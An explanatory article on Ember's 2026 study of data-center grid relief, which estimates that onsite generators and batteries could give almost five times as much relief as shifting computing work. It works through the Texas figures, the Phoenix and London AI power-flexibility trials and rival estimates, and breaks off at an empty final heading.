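# Ember's 2026 study of data centers and the grid: onsite power compared with shifting computing work

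## Why would a grid need relief from data centers?

A data center is a building or campus full of computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Many run websites, company software and cloud storage, and a fast-growing number train and run artificial intelligence. Nearly all draw electricity day and night. Where many data centers are in one region, the grid can run short of power stations or lines when other customers' demand is also high, and building more takes years. In the meantime, a data center can ease the strain by doing less computing during those hours or by running its servers on its own generators or batteries.

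Ember is a global energy think tank that publishes electricity data and advocates a faster move to clean energy. It released *Data centres for grids* on 29 October 2026. The study drew notice because it estimated that generators and batteries at data centers could give strained grids almost five times as much relief as rescheduling computing work, which developers were promoting as the remedy.

### Power and energy

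Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the total it uses over time, measured in watt-hours. A megawatt is a million watts, a gigawatt is a billion, and a terawatt is a trillion.

A data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 876 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. A real site with a 100-megawatt maximum would use somewhat less, since none runs at its maximum all year. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) equates the consumption of a data center this size with that of 100,000 households. According to Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield, in *Multiscale Grid Intelligence to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection*, the industry once reserved "hyperscale" for sites above 100 megawatts, but AI companies now plan sites of up to 5 gigawatts.

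A grid needs enough power stations, lines and transformers to supply the most power its customers draw at once. The energy they use over a year determines how much fuel the power stations burn. A data center that uses 876 gigawatt-hours evenly over a year draws 100 megawatts, but a customer that used the same energy in 876 hours would draw a gigawatt and need ten times as much capacity from power stations and lines. Most statistics about data centers are in terawatt-hours, which measure energy, but the strain on a grid depends on how many gigawatts customers draw at particular moments.

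### Why the peak matters

Grids store little electricity, so supply has to match demand from second to second. Demand is low on mild nights and high on winter evenings, when people come home, cook and turn up the heating, or on summer afternoons in places with a lot of air conditioning. Peak demand is the highest demand a grid must meet at one moment. Planners have to provide enough power plants and network capacity to meet that peak, plus a reserve for breakdowns, so part of this equipment sits idle for much of the year.

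Suppose demand in some country never falls below 20 gigawatts and reaches 40 on the coldest evening of the year. Ten data centers arrive, each drawing a steady 100 megawatts, and demand rises by one gigawatt at every hour. On a spring night, idle power plants can supply the extra gigawatt, so the country needs only more fuel. On the coldest evening, demand now reaches 41 gigawatts, and the country has to build another gigawatt of generating capacity to cover a few hours.

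If the same data centers leave the grid whenever the rest of the country needs more than 39 gigawatts, total demand never passes 40 gigawatts and the existing power stations are enough. With 100 such hours in a year, the data centers would go without grid power for a little over 1% of the time. Grid relief is the power that a data center stops drawing from the grid during a stress event, measured in gigawatts or as a share of peak demand. The same cut at three in the morning, when demand is low, would save as much energy but would not avoid the need for a new power station.

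The German think tank Agora Energiewende modelled a rule that requires data centers to be flexible in only 1.5% of the hours of the year, or about 131 hours. In the model, the rule affects just 0.6% of the electricity they use, but it makes 4 gigawatts of thermal power plant capacity unnecessary by 2035 and saves €500 million a year. These savings depend on the cuts falling in the right hours.

Lines and transformers also have to cope with the busiest hour in their own area, so the cables into one district can be full even when the country has plenty of power stations. Data centers make this more likely because they cluster. Those that serve users directly need fast connections, so developers put them near communications hubs, where the grid is often already congested. Pure Data Centres Group, a developer that contributed an industry view to the article by Morstyn and colleagues, describes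 clusters along the M4 motorway west of London and around Dublin, and reports that the most constrained areas use more than 95% of their grid capacity at peak.

When a grid has supply to spare, a large, steady customer can lower prices by spreading the fixed cost of plant and lines over more sales. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy worldwide, compares this to an airline route where reliably full planes allow cheaper tickets. But when supply is already tight, the same customer can trigger new investment and push prices up. The IEA thinks data centers are particularly likely to do this because they are big, concentrated and quick to build. They are also hard to plan for, because operators add servers gradually and often ask for a larger connection than they need at the start, so the grid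 company does not know how high the real peak will be.

### How much electricity data centers use

The IEA estimates that data centers worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average draw of about 55 gigawatts. That was about 1.7% of the world's total use, which was 28,600 terawatt-hours according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027*. The share is rising because data centers' consumption grew by 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand grew by 3%. Consumption at data centers built mainly for AI grew by 50%.

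The IEA's earlier central projection was that data centers would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of world electricity demand. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, puts the figure slightly higher, at roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) attributes this number to the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, one of several futures it models. An increase from 485 to 1,000 terawatt-hours would add some 59 gigawatts to the average draw, more than the United Kingdom's peak demand.

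Near-term figures have changed little from one forecast to the next, partly because shortages of chips, equipment and grid connections limit the fastest growth. Forecasts beyond 2030 are much less certain. Morstyn and colleagues cite IEA scenarios for 2035 that range from 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours. The energy needed for a single AI task has been falling by a factor of ten or more each year, but people are using AI far more, and some newer uses, such as video generation and long chains of reasoning, take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

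Data centers would be manageable at three percent of the world's electricity if they were spread evenly, but they are concentrated in a few places. *Characterisation and Quantification of Data Centre Flexibility for Power System Support* (2025) puts their share of demand at 25% in the US state of Virginia and over 20% in Ireland, and projects that the United States and China will account for more than 80% of the growth. Proposed data centers can be even larger relative to their grids. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed data centers could together require 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers will not build all of these, but the grid company has to deal with the applications before it knows which ones are serious.

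### The wait for a connection

A developer who wants a large connection first needs a study of what the new load would do to the network. If the network needs reinforcing, the developer usually waits for that as well. Morstyn and colleagues collect several figures for how long this takes:

| Place or task | Time |
|---|---|
| Data center connection, European average | 4 years |
| Data center connection in older hubs, including the UK, Ireland and the Netherlands | 7 to 10 years |
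| Data center connection in Virginia | 4 to 7 years |
| Building new transmission lines in Europe and the US | 5 to 15 years |

The European figures come from an earlier Ember report and the Virginia range from Bloomberg. Some new British projects have target dates in the mid-2030s. Equipment is part of the problem because average lead times for transmission cables and transformers in Europe and the United States have nearly doubled since 2021.

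Grid companies could build new lines ahead of demand, but they risk spending money on lines that are underused if a forecast data center is never built or AI needs less power than expected. In many electricity markets, customers pay for such upgrades through their bills, so households and other businesses would bear part of the loss.

Some developers generate their own power rather than wait in the queue for a grid connection. The AI company xAI built its Colossus data center in 112 days at a site with a grid connection of only 8 megawatts, and supplied it with 150 megawatts from 15 gas turbines. It later added 150 megawatts to the grid connection. That sequence is fairly typical of what developers want. The IEA finds that a grid connection is the preferred option for most data centers, and that American developers turn to their own gas plants because connections are slow.

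Grid relief matters to developers as well as grid companies. If a data center reliably cuts its draw in the few hours when the grid is most strained, the existing network may have room for it years before new lines are ready. The IEA suggests that grid operators explore non-firm connections, which give a customer access on condition that the operator can tell it to draw less power at certain times.

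### Two ways to cut the draw

If the 100-megawatt data center from the earlier example draws 40 megawatts less between five and eight o'clock on a cold evening, at the grid operator's request, the grid has to deliver 120 fewer megawatt-hours.

Load shifting means moving computing work to another hour or another site, so that the data center draws less power when the grid is strained. For example, part of the data center may be training an AI model, a long computing run that can sometimes be paused and resumed from a saved copy. At five o'clock the operator pauses enough of this work to bring the draw down to 60 megawatts, then resumes it at eight. The data center uses most of those 120 megawatt-hours later, when it does the postponed work, and if its servers were already fully booked, the model is finished three hours late. Alternatively, the operator can send the work to a data center in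 a region where the grid has room, which lowers the draw where the grid is strained.

*Data centres as energy flexibility assets*, Energy Systems Catapult's guide for local authorities, describes load shifting as scheduling non-urgent jobs for times when renewable energy is abundant. The same technique can relieve the grid, but the schedule in the guide depends on wind and solar output, not on how close the grid is to its limit. A data center could follow that schedule every day and still draw full power on the evening when the grid is most strained.

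Onsite power comes from generators or batteries at the data center that are "behind the meter", meaning on the customer's side of the utility meter, so the power they supply does not come from the grid when it is used. On the same cold evening, a data center with a large battery keeps every server running by taking 40 megawatts from the battery and 60 from the grid. The battery needs to deliver 40 megawatts and hold 120 megawatt-hours. If it held only 40 megawatt-hours, it would be empty at six o'clock, with two hours still to go. The battery has to recharge afterwards. A 40-megawatt gas generator could do the same job for as long as it had fuel.

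Whether the data center pauses a training run or uses its battery, its draw on the grid falls from 100 megawatts to 60 for three hours. Load shifting requires computing work that can be delayed or moved elsewhere. Onsite power requires equipment that somebody has to buy, permit and maintain, but the data center's users need not notice any change.

Technology companies have heavily publicized flexible power use by data centers. In September 2026, Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI, a company that makes software for adjusting data centers' power use, launched an AI Energy Management Alliance with 18 members, according to Sivaram (2026), in *Data centers can be good citizens*. Stan (2026), in *Google and Nvidia launch alliance for flexible data centres*, reports that they presented flexible power use as the answer to public worry about electricity bills, a worry that 84% of Americans share. Flexible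 power use can also include batteries. Developers most often propose load shifting, according to Ember's *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention*, the press release for its October study.

A power plant's location affects how much it relieves the grid. A company may pay for a new plant elsewhere on the grid and count its output against the data center's use. MIT CPC's *Data Centers and the Grid* (2026), a policy brief, accepts that policies that make data centers provide their own generation can reduce both their effect on peak demand and the costs to other customers. But if the plant is not at the data center, its electricity still has to travel over the public network, which adds load to the lines and transformers along the way.

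## What did Ember measure, and where does "five times" come from?

Ember calculated how much less power data centers could draw from the grid during a peak in 2030, either by shifting computing work or by switching to their own supply. It did not test any data centers. Elisabeth Cremona, who leads Ember's work on energy infrastructure, wrote the study. It covers nine markets: Texas, California and New York in the United States; Ireland, the United Kingdom and Germany in Europe; and three members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), including Malaysia.

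Ember acknowledges that data on data centers are scarce and that it took its assumptions from existing literature. Operators rarely publish how much power their servers draw each hour or how much of it goes to work that could wait. Outsiders have to estimate both and multiply the estimates, so the errors multiply too. If three numbers in such a calculation are each 25% too low, the true answer is more than twice the estimate.

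With the study, Ember published an online calculator that lets readers change the assumptions and see what happens to peak demand in each market. The calculator covers only load shifting, not onsite power.

### From servers to a share of peak demand

The load-shifting estimate starts from capacity, the most power a market's data centers are equipped to draw. Ember expects capacity to at least double in most regions between 2025 and 2030, according to *Ember señala que solo el 3 % de la capacidad* (2026), an article on the Spanish-language environmental news site EcoPortal.

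Ember's *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention but only 3% of global capacity* then divides capacity by type of work. Cloud services, companies' own IT and AI inference (running finished models to answer users) take up around 87% of the world's data center capacity in 2030. Ember treats all of this as work that must respond to users immediately and that operators cannot easily pause or move. That leaves about 13% for AI training.

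Ember estimates that about 3% of global capacity can take part in load shifting. If all of that is training capacity, as the division of work implies, Ember assumes that operators can pause or relocate a little under a quarter of their training (3 ÷ 13 ≈ 23%).

The reduction also depends on utilization. A site with a capacity of 100 megawatts may be drawing only 70 when the grid operator asks for help. If a tenth of its work can wait, pausing that work cuts demand by about 7 megawatts, not 10.

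The last step compares the saving with the market's peak demand:

*relief as a share of peak = capacity × utilization × share of work that can move ÷ peak demand*

In a hypothetical market with 10 gigawatts of data centers and a peak of 50 gigawatts, data centers running at 80% utilization draw 8 gigawatts, or 16% of the peak. If 3% of their work can move, they free 0.24 gigawatts, and peak demand falls by only just under 0.5%.

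The result depends heavily on the 87% that Ember counts as immovable. Some cloud and company computing is backups, overnight reports and other jobs that nobody is waiting for. If operators could delay a tenth of the work that Ember treats as immovable, the share of capacity able to shift would rise from 3% to almost 12%, and the relief would be nearly four times as large. Field trials and rival studies offer evidence on whether Ember's 3% is too low.

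### Results in the nine markets

Load shifting would cut peak demand by less than 0.6% in seven of the nine markets. The United Kingdom's current peak, for example, is about 45 gigawatts, so a 0.6% cut there would be 270 megawatts. According to EcoPortal, a large data center usually draws 200 to 500 megawatts. At that rate, if every data center in the country shifted all the work it could, they would free about as much power as one large site uses.

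The two exceptions are probably Ireland and Malaysia, where data centers account for an unusually large share of demand. EcoPortal's *Ember advierte que la capacidad global de los centros de datos* (2026) reports that Ember expects their share of peak demand to rise by 2030 from 19% to 24% in Ireland and from 2% to 25% in Malaysia. EcoPortal does not name the exceptions, but the projected shares suggest these two. If 3% of data center load can move, shifting it cuts the peak by more than 0.6% only where data centers make up more than 20% of the peak. The cut would be about 0.7% in Ireland and 0.75% in Malaysia at their projected shares. These figures are rough because the mix of work differs between markets and 3% is a global average.

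Data centers' share of Malaysia's electricity use would have to grow very fast to match government projections. The energy ministry expects them to use 11% of the country's power in 2027 and 21% by 2050, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026). Xinhua's *Malaysia data center growth to drive power investment, says Moody's* (2026) cites a higher government projection of 31% of electricity consumption in Peninsular Malaysia by 2035, up from 4% in 2025.

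These government figures are not directly comparable with Ember's if they measure energy over a year, because Ember's measures power at the peak. Converting Ember's figure to annual energy would make it even higher, since data centers draw power steadily and so have a larger share of a year's energy than of the peak. If Malaysia's average demand were three-quarters of its peak, data centers with 25% of the peak would use a third of the country's electricity. Ember's figure for 2030 would then be above even the higher projection for 2035.

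Many things could slow the construction, including American limits on technology exports and fears of chip smuggling, both of which The Straits Times mentions. If data centers reached only 12% of Malaysia's peak demand by 2030, shifting 3% of their load would cut the peak by less than 0.4%, and Malaysia would no longer be an exception.

On the day Ember published the study, EcoPortal reported that data centers would make up 25% of global peak demand by 2030. That cannot be right, because the IEA projects that data centers will use around 3% of the world's electricity that year, and a steady load's share of peak demand cannot be eight times its share of electricity use. EcoPortal's article the next day applies the 25% to some of the most important markets, which fits the numbers for Ireland and Malaysia.

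### Two campuses in Texas

Ember compared load shifting with onsite power at two Texas sites, Comanche Circle and Stargate Abilene, which is part of OpenAI's Stargate building program. EcoPortal's *La autogeneración de energía en centros de datos reducirá un 2 %* (2026) puts their combined planned capacity at 5.6 gigawatts. At typical utilization, shifting work at the two sites during an extreme event would free about 0.55 gigawatts, or 0.4% of the peak that the Texas grid operator projects for 2030. Switching the sites temporarily to their own power could take up to 2.7 gigawatts off the grid.

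If 0.55 gigawatts is 0.4% of the projected peak, the peak is about 137.5 gigawatts, and 2.7 gigawatts is 2% of it. Because 0.4% is rounded, the projected peak could be anywhere between about 122 and 157 gigawatts.

Limandibhratha and Kou, analysts at the research firm BloombergNEF, made a lower forecast in early 2025. In their base case, peak demand in Texas would reach 118 gigawatts in 2030, more than a third above the peak at the time. Much of the uncertainty comes from proposed projects. EcoPortal reports that requests to connect large loads add up to almost five times the state's record demand. This figure is unrelated to Ember's factor of five.

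| Texas case | Load shifting | Onsite power |
|---|---|---|
| Power taken off the grid | 0.55 GW | Up to 2.7 GW |
| Share of the campuses' 5.6 GW capacity | 10% | 48% |
| Share of a 137.5 GW peak | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Share of a 118 GW peak | 0.5% | 2.3% |

Dividing 2.7 by 0.55 gives 4.9, or "almost five times". This ratio doesn't depend on which forecast is used, because both savings are shares of the same peak.

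The forecast does affect how useful either saving would be. Limandibhratha and Kou expected the reserve margin in Texas, the amount by which supply capacity exceeds demand, to fall from 20% in 2023 to 1% by the end of the decade. On a peak of 118 gigawatts, 1% is about 1.2 gigawatts. Load shifting at two campuses would then increase the margin by almost half, and onsite power would more than triple it. Even a saving of 0.4% or 0.5% would help a grid with so little spare capacity.

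The two campuses could free about 10% of their capacity by shifting work, compared with Ember's global average of 3%, presumably because more of their computing is AI training. Texas may therefore also be an exception to the 0.6% limit. It would stay below the limit only if all its other data centers together could free no more than another 0.2% of the peak, or about 0.28 gigawatts. Roughly 9 gigawatts of data centers would free that much at the global average.

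### What the factor of five depends on

Ember's claim that onsite power offers almost five times as much relief as shifting computing work probably comes from the Texas case alone, though it sounds like a result for data centers in general. The two Texas savings give that ratio, and the 2% cut in peak demand that EcoPortal reports alongside the claim matches the 2.7 gigawatts in Texas. EcoPortal's three articles on the study give no onsite saving for any other market.

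A finance site carried the study under the headline *Behind-the-meter generation could deliver five times more grid relief* (2026), which omits "almost" and the fact that the figure comes from Texas. Ember's "up to 2.7 gigawatts" is a maximum, so 4.9 is the highest ratio the case supports. If the campuses switched only half that amount to onsite power, the ratio would be about 2.5.

EcoPortal does not report how much onsite capacity Ember assumed at each campus, or what it took to be the usual rate of utilization. The published savings are compatible with quite different assumptions:

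| If the campuses run at | They draw | Load shifting removes | Onsite power removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% of capacity | 2.7 GW | 20% of the draw | All of it |
| 80% of capacity | 4.5 GW | 12% of the draw | 60% of it |
| 100% of capacity | 5.6 GW | 10% of the draw | 48% of it |

At 48% utilization, the campuses would draw 2.7 gigawatts. Onsite power would replace all of it, and load shifting would remove a fifth. The factor of five would then depend only on the assumptions that a fifth of the work can move and that the campuses have enough generators to replace their full draw. If operators could move 40% of the work, the factor would fall to 2.5 without any change in the onsite equipment.

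But AI training sites often run nearer to 80% of capacity. At that level the campuses would draw 4.5 gigawatts, and the size of their generators and batteries would limit the relief to 2.7 gigawatts. The ratio would then mainly reflect how much onsite power Ember expected the developers to build. Enough equipment to cover the whole draw could provide about eight times as much relief as load shifting, and less equipment would reduce that advantage.

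Either way, the factor does not apply to other places. Ember expects 3% of the world's data center capacity to be able to shift, so onsite power would provide five times as much relief if it could replace grid power for 15% of capacity. In a market where data centers had almost no onsite power available during a peak, load shifting would provide more relief. At a site that mostly served websites and had generators for half its capacity, the factor would be about 16. Conditions in Texas are fairly favorable for load shifting, because the campuses have so much work that can wait, and also for onsite power, because developers there are building so much of it.

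### How much onsite power Texas developers are building

Developers have announced 40 gigawatts of onsite generation for data centers in Texas, according to EcoPortal. Permits are a better guide than announcements. Thomas (2026), in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*, counts permits for about 26 gigawatts of onsite gas plants at Texas data centers, including some 5 gigawatts that the state approved in one week in November.

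One of those permits is for Stargate Frontier, a campus that Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI in Shackelford County. It allows the power company VoltaGrid to install 620 gas engines with a total capacity of 2,582 megawatts. VoltaGrid's earlier permit allowed 210 engines and 709 megawatts, less than half of what the campus needs. Frontier alone may therefore have almost as much onsite capacity as the 2.7 gigawatts that Ember assumes its two campuses would use during an extreme event, so the assumption is not excessive by this standard.

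A plant with a permit may still not be built, though. Texas stopped approving gas plants for data centers for two months before resuming in November, and governor-elect Gina Hinojosa said during the election campaign that all data center permits should wait until new safeguards were in place. A gigawatt of onsite generation also doesn't always relieve the grid by a gigawatt. In Ember's case, the campuses draw from the grid on ordinary days and switch to onsite power during a peak. A campus that runs on its own gas engines all year adds little to peak demand, but it has no grid draw left to cut when the grid operator asks for help.

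### Using both

Ember argues that onsite power and load shifting work best together, and that the value of onsite generation depends on what developers build. It calls for clean onsite generation, although many Texas developers are choosing natural gas. As an example of a cleaner approach, EcoPortal describes a deal by the developer DayOne Data Centres in Malaysia to combine 1.5 gigawatts of solar power with large batteries.

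The benefit of combining onsite power with load shifting in Texas depends on the missing assumptions. If the campuses draw 4.5 gigawatts and their generators can supply only 2.7, they could also shift 0.55 gigawatts of work and take 3.25 gigawatts off the grid in total. If they draw only 2.7 gigawatts, their own equipment can already replace all the power they take from the grid, so load shifting would give the grid no further relief. It would still reduce the power the equipment must supply from 2.7 gigawatts to 2.15. Over a four-hour peak, the campuses would need 8.6 gigawatt-hours from batteries or generators instead of 10.8, so they could buy smaller batteries or burn less gas.

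## How much computing can really be shifted?

Ember's 3% figure assumes that only some AI training, and no other computing, can wait. In practice, operators can slow most jobs a little, stop some and send others elsewhere. How much power they save depends on the method, their customers' contracts and whether they have spare chips to catch up on the work later.

### How operators shift computing work

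The mildest method is a power cap, in which control software limits the watts drawn by each graphics processing unit (GPU). GPUs are chips that carry out many calculations at once, and they do most of the work in AI servers. A capped GPU runs at a lower speed and voltage. Power falls faster than speed at first, so a mild cap saves electricity with little loss of output, but a deep cap slows the work a lot. A cap takes effect within seconds without stopping any job. But in a large training run, thousands of GPUs exchange results after every step and all wait for the slowest, so capping a few slows the whole run.

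Pausing a training job saves more power, but the job can resume only from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. A job that saves a checkpoint every hour loses half an hour of work on average if the operator stops it without warning. With a little notice, the software can save a checkpoint first, and the job loses almost nothing. The operator can also keep the job running on fewer GPUs, which requires a checkpoint too.

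Backups, data analysis and other batch jobs are easier to postpone before they start. Their deadlines and the spare capacity available afterwards limit how much can be postponed. Suppose a data center with a capacity of 100 megawatts normally draws 80, and postpones 20 megawatts of work for three hours. It then has a backlog of 60 megawatt-hours and 20 megawatts of spare capacity, so it needs another three hours to catch up. A data center whose chips are always busy has no spare capacity to catch up. *Characterisation and Quantification of Data Centre Flexibility for Power System Support*, which models the servers, cooling and backup batteries of a single data center, finds that it can cut its power use by a different amount than it can increase it.

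Google already delays work across its data centers. According to Electricity Maps' *Google data centers shift their computations to cleaner times and locations*, Google's software compares hourly forecasts of each grid's carbon emissions with forecasts of Google's computing needs, then schedules AI training, data analysis and batch jobs for the cleanest hours. An energy analyst interviewed in Latitude Media's *Inside the AI power wars* says Google has also signed large deals with utilities for flexible power use. Neither source gives the share of Google's power use that can be moved away from a peak.

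Operators can also send work to another region. The Brussels think tank Bruegel argues that sending data over long distances costs less than sending the electricity needed to process it. A chatbot question contains very little data, and a distant data center can answer it almost as quickly as a near one. Latitude Media's *Emerald AI integrates with NVIDIA DSX Flex* describes a trial in which Emerald AI moved inference, the kind of work Ember treats as immovable, from Virginia to Chicago to relieve Virginia's winter peak while keeping response times low.

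Shifting work to a second site requires idle GPUs there with the same model loaded, possibly at an hour when that site's own users are busy. The shift may also relieve only part of the grid. Virginia's main data center region and Chicago both belong to PJM, a grid that covers all or part of 13 states, so moving work from Virginia to Chicago eases the load on the lines into Virginia, but PJM's power plants still have to supply about as much as before.

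Training is harder to move. A petabyte of training data takes 22 hours to cross a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, so the operator needs a copy at the second site before a grid problem starts. Privacy law or a customer's contract may also forbid sending the data abroad.

Many data center companies can't use any of these methods on their own. A colocation company, for example, owns the building and leases space to tenants who own the servers. It doesn't control what those servers run, so it can offer the grid operator a cut in computing only if its tenants agree. Cloud providers control their servers but promise customers a certain level of service.

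### The Phoenix trial

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of Emerald AI's control software at an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona. *Nature Energy* later published the results. The test cluster had 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs in 32 servers and ran a mix of training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset) and inference.

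The team gave each job one of four flexibility levels. The software had to leave jobs at the strictest level alone. At the other levels it could reduce a job's average output by up to 10%, 25% or 50% over three to six hours. The team prepared four mixes of jobs, in which "training" includes fine-tuning:

| Mix | Training share | GPUs running protected jobs | Output lost if every other job slowed to its limit |
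|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 19% | 36% |
| 2 | 50% | 44% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | None | 35% |
| 4 | 90% | 13% | 38% |

The last two columns show how much slack the jobs had, which depended on the number of servers the team assigned to each job. If power fell only in proportion to output, a 25% power cut would use up all the slack in the second mix. Power caps reduce electricity use by a larger percentage than they reduce output, so the software would still have some slack left after a cut of that size.

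The two utilities that serve the Phoenix area set the targets. During each utility's peak, on 1 and 3 May 2025, the software had to cut the cluster's power by 25% from its average, hold the cut for three hours, and take 15 minutes to ramp down and up. Afterwards, the cluster had to stay below its earlier draw so catching up would not create a new peak. The software met these targets both times. On 1 May it paused some jobs and gave others fewer GPUs, and on 3 May it combined pauses with power caps.

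A third test imitated an emergency in California in August 2020, cutting power use by 15% and then by another 10%. The team ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs in all, and no job slowed by more than its flexibility level allowed. Using power caps to slow all the flexible jobs gave the best average output, while pausing jobs, starting with the most flexible, affected the fewest.

When the team capped GPU power at middling levels, the initial training of models lost more output than inference or fine-tuning did. This result does not fit a simple division between flexible training and inflexible inference. Inference may therefore suit a mild cap if users accept slightly slower answers. The trial did not test this for live services, because the team left real-time inference alone.

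The 25% cut applies only to the GPUs, which draw part of a data center's power. If GPUs used 60% of a site's power, the same cut would lower the site's draw by 15%, plus whatever the cooling system saved. Before the tests, the team measured how each job responded to power limits, which would be harder in a commercial data center where new jobs arrive all day. Ten of the paper's 15 authors worked for Emerald AI, although outside utilities set the targets.

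### The London trial

Emerald AI ran a second trial in December 2025 at a new London data center owned by the cloud company Nebius. The trial used a cluster of 96 newer Nvidia GPUs that drew 130 kilowatts. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, reports the results. EPRI is a research institute for the power industry, and National Grid owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales.

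Over five days, National Grid and EPRI sent the cluster 22 requests to cut its power, some without warning. One request imitated the sudden loss of two British power plants in August 2019, and the cluster cut its draw by 30% within 40 seconds. It took about a minute to make a 40% cut requested without warning. Other cuts of 10% to 40% lasted from two hours to more than ten. During the longest, a 10% cut, the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal output.

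This trial fixed two weaknesses of the one in Phoenix. The team checked its figures against meters on the server racks, so the measured power included processors, storage and networking as well as GPUs. A scheduler also picked jobs at random, so the software had to learn how each job behaved as it went along. But all the jobs the report lists were training or fine-tuning. Many finished within an hour, so the software could sometimes save power by delaying the next job. A training run that occupies thousands of GPUs for weeks has fewer natural breaks.

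The cluster was also tiny. A 30% cut from 130 kilowatts is 39 kilowatts, about what 13 electric kettles use. In another test, the cluster cut its power to mirror a surge in British demand after a Euro 2020 football match, when millions of viewers put the kettle on. The real surge was nearly 1 gigawatt. Britain would need 2.5 gigawatts of similar AI clusters running at full power to cancel it with cuts of 40%. All the data centers connected in Great Britain in 2025 had a total capacity of 2.4 gigawatts, and most of them were not training AI models.

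### From one cluster to a whole market

Varun Sivaram, Emerald AI's founder, said in National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* that the same approach would work at much larger sites. Power caps and pauses should work on any modern GPU. But Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius acknowledge in their report that a 100-megawatt site adds complications, since software has to coordinate power, airflow and cooling across thousands of GPUs. The partners planned to test this at Aurora, a Virginia data center of nearly 100 megawatts due in 2026.

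The mix of work is a bigger obstacle to applying the results across a market. Training and fine-tuning made up 50% to 90% of the computing in Phoenix and all the listed jobs in London, but Ember puts training at only 13% of computing worldwide. If operators could cut the power of all that training by 25%, as in Phoenix, they would free 3.3% of capacity, almost the same as Ember's estimate. With London's deepest cut of 40%, they would free 5.2%.

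The Phoenix trial could also support a deeper cut in training. In the second mix, 44% of the GPUs ran jobs that the software could not adjust. If those GPUs drew an average amount of power, the other jobs had to use about 44% less to reduce the whole cluster's power by 25%. Cutting the power of all AI training by that same 44% or so would free 5.8% of the world's data center capacity. The trials are therefore consistent with freeing between 3% and 6% of capacity, as long as cloud services, company computing and inference stay at full power.

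Emerald AI's results are less consistent with Ember's Texas case, where load shifting removes only 12% of the load if the two campuses draw 4.5 gigawatts. A 25% cut would remove 1.1 gigawatts, and onsite power would then provide 2.4 times as much relief as load shifting instead of almost five times. If the campuses draw only 2.7 gigawatts, a 25% cut would remove about 0.7 gigawatts, and onsite power would provide four times as much relief. These ratios assume that the campuses mostly do the kinds of work that Emerald AI tested.

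The organizers chose the jobs in both trials, so neither trial shows how many paying customers would accept a slowdown. Colangelo and colleagues expect operators would have to offer lower prices or more computing time to persuade customers to accept flexible service. If only half the customers with suitable work agreed, the 3% to 6% would become 1.5% to 3%.

### Rival estimates

Several organizations publish much higher figures than Ember's, but most of those figures include more than computing. The table of methods in *Easing Data Centre Integration in Europe* (2026) includes two forms of load shifting, moving work to another site and delaying it. It also includes adjusting the cooling, running backup generators, and using both the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a battery system that keeps servers running in the first minutes of an outage, and larger batteries that can cover the load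 for longer. Öko-Institut's *Data centres and flexibility* likewise separates flexible computing from supporting equipment and newly added equipment. It finds useful potential in data centers but concludes that operational and economic barriers limit how much of that potential they use.

The Renewable Energy Association (REA), a UK trade body, has one of the most optimistic estimates. Its report *The grid's new best friend* (2026) estimates that modern data centers can readily adjust around 50% of their load. The REA expects this to add 1.6 to 3.3 gigawatts of flexible capacity in the United Kingdom by 2035, based on work by the consultancy ECA. The options the report describes include generators and batteries as well as moving or postponing computing work.

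These numbers can be compared with a forecast from Britain's grid operator, quoted by REA, that data centers in Great Britain will use 33 terawatt-hours in 2035, an average draw of 3.8 gigawatts. Cutting 1.6 gigawatts would reduce that draw by 42%, and cutting 3.3 gigawatts would reduce it by 88%. Shifting computing work alone could hardly achieve the larger cut, unless ECA assumes many more data centers than the grid operator does.

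BloombergNEF's earlier estimate, made with the equipment maker Eaton and the Norwegian power company Statkraft, is higher still. New Power's *Data and computing demand raises interest for flexibility* reports that data centers in the United Kingdom, Germany, Ireland, Norway and the Netherlands could provide 16.9 gigawatts of flexibility. Their expected demand in 2030 was only 5.4 to 7 gigawatts, so shutting them all down would reduce demand by at most 7 gigawatts. The other 9.9 gigawatts or more must come from exporting power to the grid, or from counting the same megawatt twice when a battery and a generator could both replace it.

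| Estimate | Size | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ember, world, 2030 | 3% of capacity | Computing work |
| Ember, two Texas campuses, 2030 | Up to 48% of capacity | Onsite power |
| REA, United Kingdom | Around 50% of load | Computing work, batteries and generators |
| BloombergNEF, five European countries, 2030 | 240% to 310% of demand | Computing work, batteries, generators and exports |

REA's 50% is close to the 48% that onsite power provides in Texas, although it looks incompatible with Ember's 3%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as flexibility. Quoting 50% as the share of computing that can wait is a misreading of the estimate.

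Colangelo and colleagues cite research by Tyler Norris and others at Duke University to argue that the existing US grid could accommodate 100 gigawatts of new data center capacity if data centers cut their power by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year. That is 2.3% of the hours in a year, and the cuts would reduce the data centers' annual electricity use by about 0.6%. The 100-gigawatt figure causes similar confusion because it assumes that data centers can make these cuts, without showing that they can or that their customers would agree.

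Disagreement remains over work that is neither AI training nor urgent. REA gives archiving, backups and large-scale data processing as examples of jobs that can wait. It also cites ECA's finding that data centers used for inference may run at about 40% of capacity, and those shared by many tenants at 20% to 35%. These sites have less power to give up during a peak because much of their capacity is already idle, but they have plenty of room to catch up on postponed work or take in work from elsewhere.

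### What idle chips cost

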